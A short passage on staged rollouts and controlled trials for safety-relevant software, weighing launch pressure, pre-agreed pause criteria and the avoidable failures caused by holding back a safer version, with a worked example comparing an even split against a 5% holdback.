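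A rival's launch raises the commercial cost of a 24-week sequence without making the payments assistant any safer. Factorial designs save time by testing several low-risk changes at once. Sanghi (2026), in *Staged rollouts become safety evidence*, recommends saving the heaviest checks on vehicle software for changes that affect safety and using a shorter trial for the rest. Sanghi also recommends agreeing beforehand which results would pause a release. Otherwise, people under pressure to launch may explain away a bad result.

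**Withholding a safer version does harm.** Suppose a new version cuts serious failures from 20 to 10 per million sessions. At a million sessions a week, an even split would probably reveal the improvement in about five weeks, but sessions on the old version would have about 25 avoidable failures in that time. A 5% holdback would cause only one avoidable failure every two weeks, but would take months to give an equally clear answer. If shadow running and precursors already suggest that the new version is safer, the smaller holdback is easier to justify, and the company should end it as soon as the result is clear enough to act on.
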